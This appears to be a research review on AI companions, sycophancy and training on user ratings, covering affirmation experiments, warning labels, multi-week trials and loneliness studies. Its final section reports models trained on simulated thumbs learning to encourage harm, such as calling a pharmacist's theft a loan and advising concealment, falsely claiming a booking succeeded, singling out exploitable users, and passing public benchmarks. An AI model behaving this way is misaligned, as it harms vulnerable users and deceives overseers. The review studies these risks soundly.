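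The study doesn't show that the template caused the high ratings, because it didn't vary the template alone. The highly rated replies also rarely asked a question to understand the person better. In the first sample, only 1% to 11% of each model's replies did, yet most of the users in the two-week trial by Quan and colleagues said they valued clarifying questions. People who rate a single reply don't see what a question would have led to, so their ratings may favour companions that guess instead of asking.

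People in these experiments also see the template only briefly. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice its predictable rhythm after several conversations. A regular user might then find the same opening irritating, or come to expect it from friends too.

### Affirmation and willingness to make amends

Feeling heard can also strengthen people's belief that they can cope. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) found this effect in two studies of people who had suffered verbal harassment and received replies from general-purpose language models with no special training in emotional support. The measure is still a self-report, but it concerns the person's own abilities rather than the quality of the reply. Harassment is a favourable case, because the victim is usually not at fault and a reply that takes their side is warranted. Quarrels in which both people may be at fault are a harder test.

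Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven language models affirm what a user has done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's action in about 87% of cases on average, 48 percentage points more than the 39% for human advisers. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature, they affirmed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which makes it a difference in percentage points. It is easy to misread as a relative increase, but on the general requests the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans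 did.

The percentages for advice and harmful acts count only replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice (29%) and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts (22%). In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting the remaining replies give the same pattern. The human advisers were Reddit commenters and professional columnists. Real friends might affirm the user more, because they have a friendship to protect. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

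Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from Reddit, where the consensus was that the person in their position was in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

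| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirmation on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

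The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a reply against them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

People nevertheless preferred the affirming model. In the live chats, they rated its replies 9% higher, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. These increases are modest, but all favour the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

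The comparison's one serious weakness is that the second model was hostile to the user's case rather than neutral. The results would look the same if affirmation had no effect and disapproval made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic model with a neutral one, in an additional 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproval. But the two experiments measured different things, and a person can become surer of being right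 without thinking worse of the other side.

Reddit users had judged the person in the imagined conflicts to be in the wrong, which provides at least an outside standard. But nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. Someone who had done nothing wrong would have got worse advice from the disapproving model, and would have been right to rate it lower.

The first experiment also varied warmth separately from affirmation. Cheng and colleagues rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend or like a machine, and found no detectable effect of tone on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer therefore probably can't remove the harm of sycophancy by making a companion sound colder. The finding doesn't cover training a model to be warm, which can change what it says as well as how it sounds.

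### Labels and warnings

In the second experiment, participants read a reply labelled as written by either a person or an AI, though an AI had written all of them. They rated the supposed human higher for quality and integrity and were more inclined to return for more advice. But affirmation changed their judgement of the conflict about equally whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

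An explicit warning does little better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The banner above the chat was either blank, a statement that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

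The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any of the measures, including how understood, validated and cared for people felt. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding, because people chatting with a chatbot presumably already know that it is an AI, whereas the label in the earlier experiment removed a belief that a human had written the reply.

Both warnings about sycophancy slightly reduced trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and the intention to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). They did not reduce how understood people felt, and did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter. For the fuller warning, the 95% interval for willingness to make amends ran from −0.12 to +0.09, which rules out a useful improvement.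 A small benefit remains possible for how right people thought they were, because the intervals for the two warnings reached −0.19 and −0.20.

One explanation the researchers give is that people weigh a warning deliberately, while sycophancy may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warning did not affect. If so, a companion could keep its influence over users who would say in a survey that they don't trust it.

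### What people expect of friends afterwards

Sycophantic AI seems to supply the kind of support that people normally want from each other. In their first study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants rated emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support (d = 0.64) as much more important from a person than from an AI, and information as about equally important from both.

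In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated it higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), and said it left them more certain about what to do (d = 0.39). Ratings of informational support hardly differed (d = 0.07, not significant).

GPT-4o tended to validate users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers removed any validating or affirming language from the neutral AI's replies in a second step. This removed flattery, but probably also deserved comfort, such as telling someone that grief after a miscarriage is natural. The difference of 0.54 in emotional support therefore includes both real support and flattery, and the experiment can't show how much of it was sycophancy in the strict sense.

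In the third study, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

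An effect of 0.18 is small, and the prediction might be accurate, since explaining a problem to a busy sister takes more effort than typing it to a machine that always agrees. The second result may matter more, because someone who feels that a problem is settled may never take it to the friend who would have disagreed with them. Nobody in this study went on to have the conversation, so we don't know how many would have skipped it.

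### Letting users choose a style

If some people want affirmation and others want a challenge, a company could offer both and let users decide, which would avoid the paternalism of overriding their ratings. In their fifth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation for three turns with each of three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that questioned their views. The AIs appeared in random order, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and people then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

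People chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, well above the one third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style is unlikely to be a sufficient remedy. This seems right for a menu that works like their experiment. Most users would choose the style that pleases them, and a company that treated those choices as feedback would get the same bias as it does from ratings. But a menu would still help people like the 45.4% of participants who preferred a neutral or challenging AI. They would be worse off if every companion were sycophantic by default.

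The study tests which style appeals to people straight after a brief chat. The result might be different if they chose at a calm moment and reviewed the choice months later. In the first study, people who had not yet talked to any AI said that emotional and esteem support mattered less to them from a machine, which hints that their considered preferences may differ from their choices after a chat. However, explicitly warning people about sycophancy barely reduced their wish to return, which is a reason not to expect a large difference.

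Users may also want to reverse their choice, as Alice did when she asked for the burger. A delay before the switch takes effect might help a user who asks for the sycophantic style in the middle of a quarrel, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Prompted personas and trained models

These experiments measure outcomes within minutes of a chat. A man who finishes a conversation convinced that he was right may still ring his sister the next day, after hearing what his wife thinks. An effect too small to notice after one conversation could also build up over fifty. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial for this reason, and found that people with the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Researchers also can't tell from a single chat whether the user follows the advice, or whether it turns out well.

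The sycophantic chatbots were also personas that the researchers created by writing instructions for GPT-4o. This controls the experiment well, because two versions of the same model can differ only in whether they take the user's side. But a persona affirms people because it was instructed to. A model trained on ratings affirms them when doing so has led to high ratings, so it may flatter one user, correct another, and use methods that no researcher thought to put in a prompt. Its flattery may also be much subtler than a persona's, and so harder for users to notice.

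Cheng and colleagues checked that their persona endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, so its overall rate of affirmation was realistic. The persona could still have differed from those systems in which users it affirmed. This matters because siding with nearly everybody in arguments about washing-up is less dangerous than siding mostly with people who are about to cut off their families.

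The live chats allow a prediction about training. People rated the affirming model's replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. If a companion started out affirming half the time and disapproving the other half, the covariance between affirmation (counted as 1 or 0) and the rating would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.46, or about 0.12. Given that covariance, the result that Shapira and colleagues proved implies that a small amount of training on those ratings should make affirmation more common. The size of the change is much harder to predict, because a real companion seldom chooses between full approval and full condemnation. Most of its alternatives are milder, such as asking what the other person might say, and users may like some of those as much as affirmation.

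## Randomised trials over several weeks

People may rate an AI highly after one chat but like it less after twenty, or get no benefit from it. To test this, researchers have to assign each person to one version of the AI, have them talk to it for days or weeks, and repeat the same questions.

### Setting warmth from inside the model

The most detailed such trial, by Kirk and colleagues, ran in spring 2025. In it, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The versions differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own, confided in the user and showed a personal interest in them.

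Researchers usually create such differences by writing instructions for the model. Kirk and colleagues changed its internal calculations instead. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the conversation so far. The researchers trained one more list of the same length, called a steering vector, on nearly 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They adjusted this vector, v, until adding it to the activations made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the detached reply more likely. During the trial, the model worked with

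activations + λv,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At zero, the model behaved as it normally would. If Nadia told the warmest version that her father had given her brother the news first, it might reply that its heart sank for her and that it knows how it feels to be the last to hear. The coldest might list three ways of raising the matter with her father.

Steering is also harder for users to undo than written instructions. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved strongly steered versions by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved models given written instructions by about four points. Such requests changed the unsteered model's style just as easily, so the main results exclude it and compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones. This contrast is larger than the one between a warm AI and an ordinary one, and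 part of any difference may come from the coldness.

The vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its warm versions probably still agreed with users more than its cold ones did, and the results can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreeing with users.

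Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to personal or political topics, and to an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions of the AI.

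### What lasted and what faded

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Less than half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, so people seem to have found the warm AI more pleasant but not more useful.

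Perceived understanding, which pools ratings of feeling connected, understood and noticed, was 10.3 points higher with the warm versions. It fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. The published slopes imply that the warm versions kept most of their lead, which shrank from about 11.5 points in the first week to about 9 in the fourth.

The appeal of personal topics also faded. In the first session, people who discussed their own lives rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy, but the two groups' average ratings over the month did not detectably differ. Over the same month, the personal group's reliance on the AI grew, and the gap in reliance between the groups widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts widened from 4.2 to 9.3 points.

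The moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) scored highest for engagement, and the warmest scored lower. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at λ = 0.5. A developer who optimised for engagement ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid the warmest version, but not the version that users became most attached to.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues suspected that something similar could happen with AI companions. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was to measure liking, and separation distress as the main measure of wanting.

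Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week overall and slightly faster with warmer versions, whose engagement ratings fell over the same period. People who spent a month with a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

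Separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good, and people can be sad that something is over without craving more of it. How often people return by choice would be better evidence, but participants in this trial were expected to talk to the AI every weekday.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. If so, three weeks of daily use can create a habit without any relationship.

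In the goodbye test at the end of the month, 44% of participants stayed on their own time to say goodbye to the AI. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation (roughly 44% compared with 28% of participants).

People did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions than to the cold ones, because the coldest version also received many goodbyes. Afterwards, 15.8% of people felt more negative about the AI with the coldest version, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the others. Some may have said goodbye hoping for a kinder ending than they got, and others out of politeness or curiosity. The test therefore probably measures attachment along with other reasons for saying goodbye.

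### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

The pattern was more common with the warm versions, at about 25% compared with 21% for the cold ones, based on the published odds ratio. That is one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one extra person in 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

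The estimate of one in 23 is fragile. The researchers used a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, so an ordinary 95% interval would extend to about zero difference. They also classified people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point over the month could count the same as someone whose liking collapsed. The trend in wanting is based on at most four Friday answers, the last given as the conversations ended.

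The combination of falling liking and rising wanting was also not unusually common. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both, but only 23.0% did. People whose wanting rose were therefore more likely than others to also like the AI more. The warm versions may have produced extra "dependency" mostly because liking for them tended to fall, so more people met that part of the definition.

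No clinician assessed the participants, and the classification doesn't measure whether anyone lost sleep, money or friends. Kirk and colleagues suggest that addiction may be the wrong comparison for most users. They think it's more accurate to say that time with an AI displaces better uses of that time, though they don't rule out serious harm to vulnerable people.

### Wellbeing after a month

Despite their different ratings, the warm and cold groups had similar wellbeing at the end of the month. They differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. The small improvement in mood after conversations with the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session.

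The warmth in this trial behaved like empty pleasing (B) in the model, rather than real support (Q), because it raised ratings of liking but left helpfulness unchanged. The model also assumed that B does some lasting harm, but on average there was no sign of that within four weeks. On this evidence, a developer who trained for warmth would waste effort on something that doesn't improve wellbeing, but would not make the typical user worse off in a month.

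Both groups talked to an AI, so comparing them can't show whether talking to one helps. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared each group with people who had only one conversation. After a month of personal conversations, emotional health was about the same as after a single conversation (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). After a month of arguing about policy, it was 0.09 standard deviations higher. The interval printed for that second result, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on 0.09, so it probably contains a misprint. The benefit, if real, came from a topic few people would choose for comfort. The researchers suggest that personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that would have done more good if spent on politics. They limit this conclusion to general-purpose AI, not systems trained to provide therapy.

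The trial changed participants' views of AI more than their health. Those given a warm version rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. By the end, they also rated AI systems in general 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for being conscious. People who come to see a companion as a friend may judge its replies by different standards, which could affect later ratings.

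### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the AI agreed with users and kept the instructions about its tone constant. In the fourth of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants assigned an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about dilemmas chosen from a list of 16. The researchers weighted the list towards situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement is most likely to cause harm in those situations. The effects might therefore be weaker in ordinary use.

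People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. They also found its conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, warmth did not affect helpfulness. Agreeing with people may be more effective than being friendly at persuading them that they have received good advice.

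Outside the conversations, the effects were small and did not appear on every measure. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51, against 5.70 for people with the neutral AI (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03) and felt about equally understood by them. The gap between how inclined people were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group. The groups did not differ in intellectual humility or emotional wellbeing.

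Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the four primary outcomes. The sycophantic AI was compared with neutral AI rather than with no AI, because the no-AI group filled in only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction was lower because friends compared poorly with an AI that so easily made people feel understood. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for the effect on its own.

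That may be right, but the lead partly measures how understood people feel by their friends. Someone whose friends have been distant lately will have a smaller lead and be less satisfied with their social life, whatever the AI does. The researchers randomised the AI, not the lead, so the 41% could partly reflect this overlap.

### Why feeling understood fell in one trial and rose in the other

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic or neutral AI felt more understood. The trials differ in many ways that could matter:

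| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Three pooled statements on connection, awareness and understanding | Feeling understood by the AI |
| When people answered | On Fridays, about the week | After each conversation |
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector | GPT-4o with written instructions |
| What varied | Warmth, self-disclosure and simulated emotion | Agreement with the user |
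| Topics | Personal life or UK politics | Personal dilemmas |
| Memory of earlier chats | For half the participants | None |
| Schedule | 20 conversations in four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks |
| Participants | UK adults, 2025 | US adults, 2026 |

Memory is the easiest explanation to reject. Ibrahim and colleagues found that ratings rose even though their AI forgot everything between chats, which one might expect to make people feel less understood. Kirk and colleagues found the fall in all their conditions, including the half with memory.

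*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, also suggests that an AI's memory has a limited effect on how people rate it. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days. The AI had access to earlier conversations for some participants, to answers from a long questionnaire for others, and to no prior information about the rest. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about d = 0.30, so it could have missed smaller ones.

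The traits the researchers varied can't explain why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in the other either. The rise in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't require sycophancy, because it also occurred with the neutral AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users came to feel less understood even with the cold versions, so warmth wasn't necessary for the fall. These traits may explain why the changes were steeper in some groups. Agreement may continue to make users feel understood as long as they have new dilemmas, whereas a program's claims about its own life may lose their effect over time.

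The difference in measures remains a possible explanation. Kirk and colleagues pooled three statements, only one of which is about whether the AI "really understands me". People tended to answer all three alike, but average ratings of connection could still fall over a month while those of understanding held steady. Reanalysing the answers to the statement about understanding could test this.

The timing of the question could also matter. After a chat about a new dilemma, a user can judge whether the AI understood that dilemma, and it may do so every time. If she is asked about the whole week, she may judge more broadly, and by the third week she may have noticed that the AI knows her no better than it did in the first.

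The published results can't distinguish these possibilities from the effects of the model or the schedule. GPT-4o may have been more enjoyable to talk to than the smaller Llama model, and talking every weekday may be more tiring than talking four times a week. Topic is a weaker explanation. People who discussed personal matters felt 3.5 points more understood than those who discussed politics, but the fall that Kirk and colleagues report was not confined to political conversations.

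Dropout might also contribute a little. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with an AI did not complete all twelve sessions. If people who felt misunderstood were more likely to leave, the average rating among those who stayed would rise. The researchers used a statistical method that accounts for such dropout when people's earlier answers predict who leaves, but it can't correct for someone who quits after one bad conversation and never rates it.

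A trial could settle much of this disagreement by asking the same users both sets of questions, after each chat and again on Fridays. The disagreement matters less for training than it first appears, because in both trials the version that people rated as more understanding at the beginning was still rated higher at the end.

### Voices, advice and strangers

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

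That last result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot heavily. Heavy use might make people lonelier, or loneliness might make them use it more. The same problem affects an earlier result from this trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that voice was associated with better wellbeing once they adjusted for time spent. But the assigned version can influence how long people talk. If an engaging voice draws contented people into long chats, while only unhappy people type for an hour, then comparing hour-long users of each version will make voice look better for wellbeing than it is, so the finding of no significant effects is safer to rely on.

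Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. We may therefore learn little from a trial's average result about the people who use AI most as a companion. A trial of 981 ordinary users will include few of them, and a harm to 2% of participants would barely change the average.

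In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up was at two weeks and that the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes advice. The study found no significant long-term difference in wellbeing between people who got advice and people who had a casual conversation.

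Some participants would surely have done the same without the advice, especially if the AI endorsed a plan they already had. The 75% is still a reason to take sycophancy seriously. When an AI tells a user like Nadia to stay at home on Christmas Day, there's a fair chance she will.

Most of these trials compare one AI with another, but *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with a person. For two weeks, first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Of the 296 students, only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal.

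Li and colleagues had designed Sam to give consistent support based on research into relationships, so unsupportive replies are unlikely to explain the result. The fellow student had an advantage that Sam could not match, since the two students might meet in person and become friends. This makes the comparison realistic for new students, but less so for people who may have nobody to talk to except an AI, such as someone who is housebound or awake at four in the morning.

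Some studies do report benefits, including one described by PsyPost in which conversations with the companion app Replika alleviated loneliness. Metko, summarising the experiment with Sam, writes that AI may suit people who need an immediate lift in mood but that human relationships do more for loneliness in the long run. These findings are compatible, because a chat can make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later.

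No trial here lasted longer than four weeks. The only evidence over longer periods comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and links sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, which the researchers corrected for statistically. People may also have turned to the app because they had drifted away from their friends. A second survey, reported by 404 Media, questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and also linked chatbot use to loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of time with others after three weeks, but a gradual loss over a year could easily be too small to detect that soon.

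### Early ratings, late ratings and wellbeing

The trials mostly compare group averages, but a developer who trains on ratings also needs to know whether the users who rate a companion highly are the ones who benefit. *Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis from Princeton, examined this among 52 Replika users from the trial by Guingrich and Graziano. Their conversations contained 36,027 turns, about 33 per person per day. Users' preference for the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing.

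With 52 people, a correlation must be about 0.27 to differ significantly from zero, so the thesis could easily have missed a modest link in either direction. In the transcripts, users who talked about themselves negatively, expressed distress or went over the same negative thoughts tended to rate the chatbot higher. They may have valued it because they were struggling, in which case their ratings partly measured their need. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour replies that keep such conversations going. The thesis tested dozens of types of behaviour against several outcomes, so some of its individual links are probably due to chance.

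An obvious remedy is to ask users for ratings later, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this would help. They conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Its lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 but did not reverse. A result proved by Shapira and colleagues implies that a small amount of training pushes a companion towards warmth in proportion to this lead, so training on the later ratings would still push it that way, but only a little over a third as strongly.

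Waiting until the fourth week works less well for ratings of understanding. The warm versions' lead on these ratings fell only from about 11.5 points to 9, so a developer who waited would keep nearly 80% of the original push towards warmth, along with any sycophancy that came with it.

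## Experiments that train models on ratings

The trials show which replies people rate highly, so they suggest how training on ratings would change a companion. To test this, researchers have to train a model on ratings, or on a quality that raises them, and compare its replies before and after.

Early evidence came from studies of existing models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models tend to confirm users' beliefs. Williams and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that people sometimes favour replies that support their own biases, a preference that training on human judgements could pass on to a model. But they note that a model may also pick up sycophancy from the text it first learns from, and that how much each source contributes is unclear. Training one model and observing how it changes avoids this problem.

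### A loop of simulated thumbs

In 2024, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in nearly all their tests, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs up and thumbs down. Doing this with real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so language models played the users. In the therapy-like setting, which is the closest to companionship, the loop works like this:

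1. A language model writes thousands of opening situations. Each has a short profile of a user and a message about a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger.
2. The model in training replies to a sample of them.
3. Another model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the chats as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and drop the rest. Out of 160 chats, they would keep 10 of each.
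5. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single thumbs and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.
6. The updated model answers a new sample, and the loop repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The model began giving harmful replies within a few rounds of training, although no step instructed it to encourage harmful behaviour and its earlier safety training worked against such replies. If a user longs for a drink, nearly all of the model's first replies advise against it, but some do so less firmly. A simulated user who wants the drink rates those replies higher, so the next version of the model starts out slightly less firm, and its best-rated replies are less firm still.

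In one chat, a pharmacist with a gambling habit says she is thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and just needs someone to tell her it's okay. The trained model calls her plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan, and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices.

The same loop produced different behaviour in each of the four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
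|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a first try at something harmful | The good time they had after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

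### Singling out 2% of users

Many people in a therapy-like chat would give a companion a low rating for encouraging them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into a group that rewarded such encouragement and a group that rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still treating the other 98% properly.

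At first, the profiles described the users who rewarded harmful encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy for the model to identify. The researchers then removed these descriptions and used an equal mix of users who rewarded it and users who didn't. When the only difference between the two groups was a favourite colour, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible users. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it relied on what users said later in the chat. It behaved harmfully in 75% of chats with users who rewarded this and in 20% of chats with users who didn't, so some people got bad advice because the model mistook them for users who would reward it. A companion that has talked to a person for months has much more information about them to use.

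Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, although the researchers had expected such tests to reveal the harmful behaviour. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. These tests consist of general questions, without the cues the model uses to recognise which kind of user it has. To detect the harm, a developer would have to test the companion on conversations like those it trained on, and look separately at the users most likely to reward harm.

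Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning almost never led it to withhold that advice. A reviewer who skimmed the reasoning might well mistake it for concern for the user.

### What simulated users can show

The researchers wrote instructions for simulated users who liked encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people would reward a companion for approving of their drinking, or how common the harm would be. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are artificial: the booking tool always failed, and doing something harmful led to a good experience. The simulated users also rated every chat, whereas real users can ignore the thumbs button, so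 a model might learn from a 2% minority much more slowly from real ratings.

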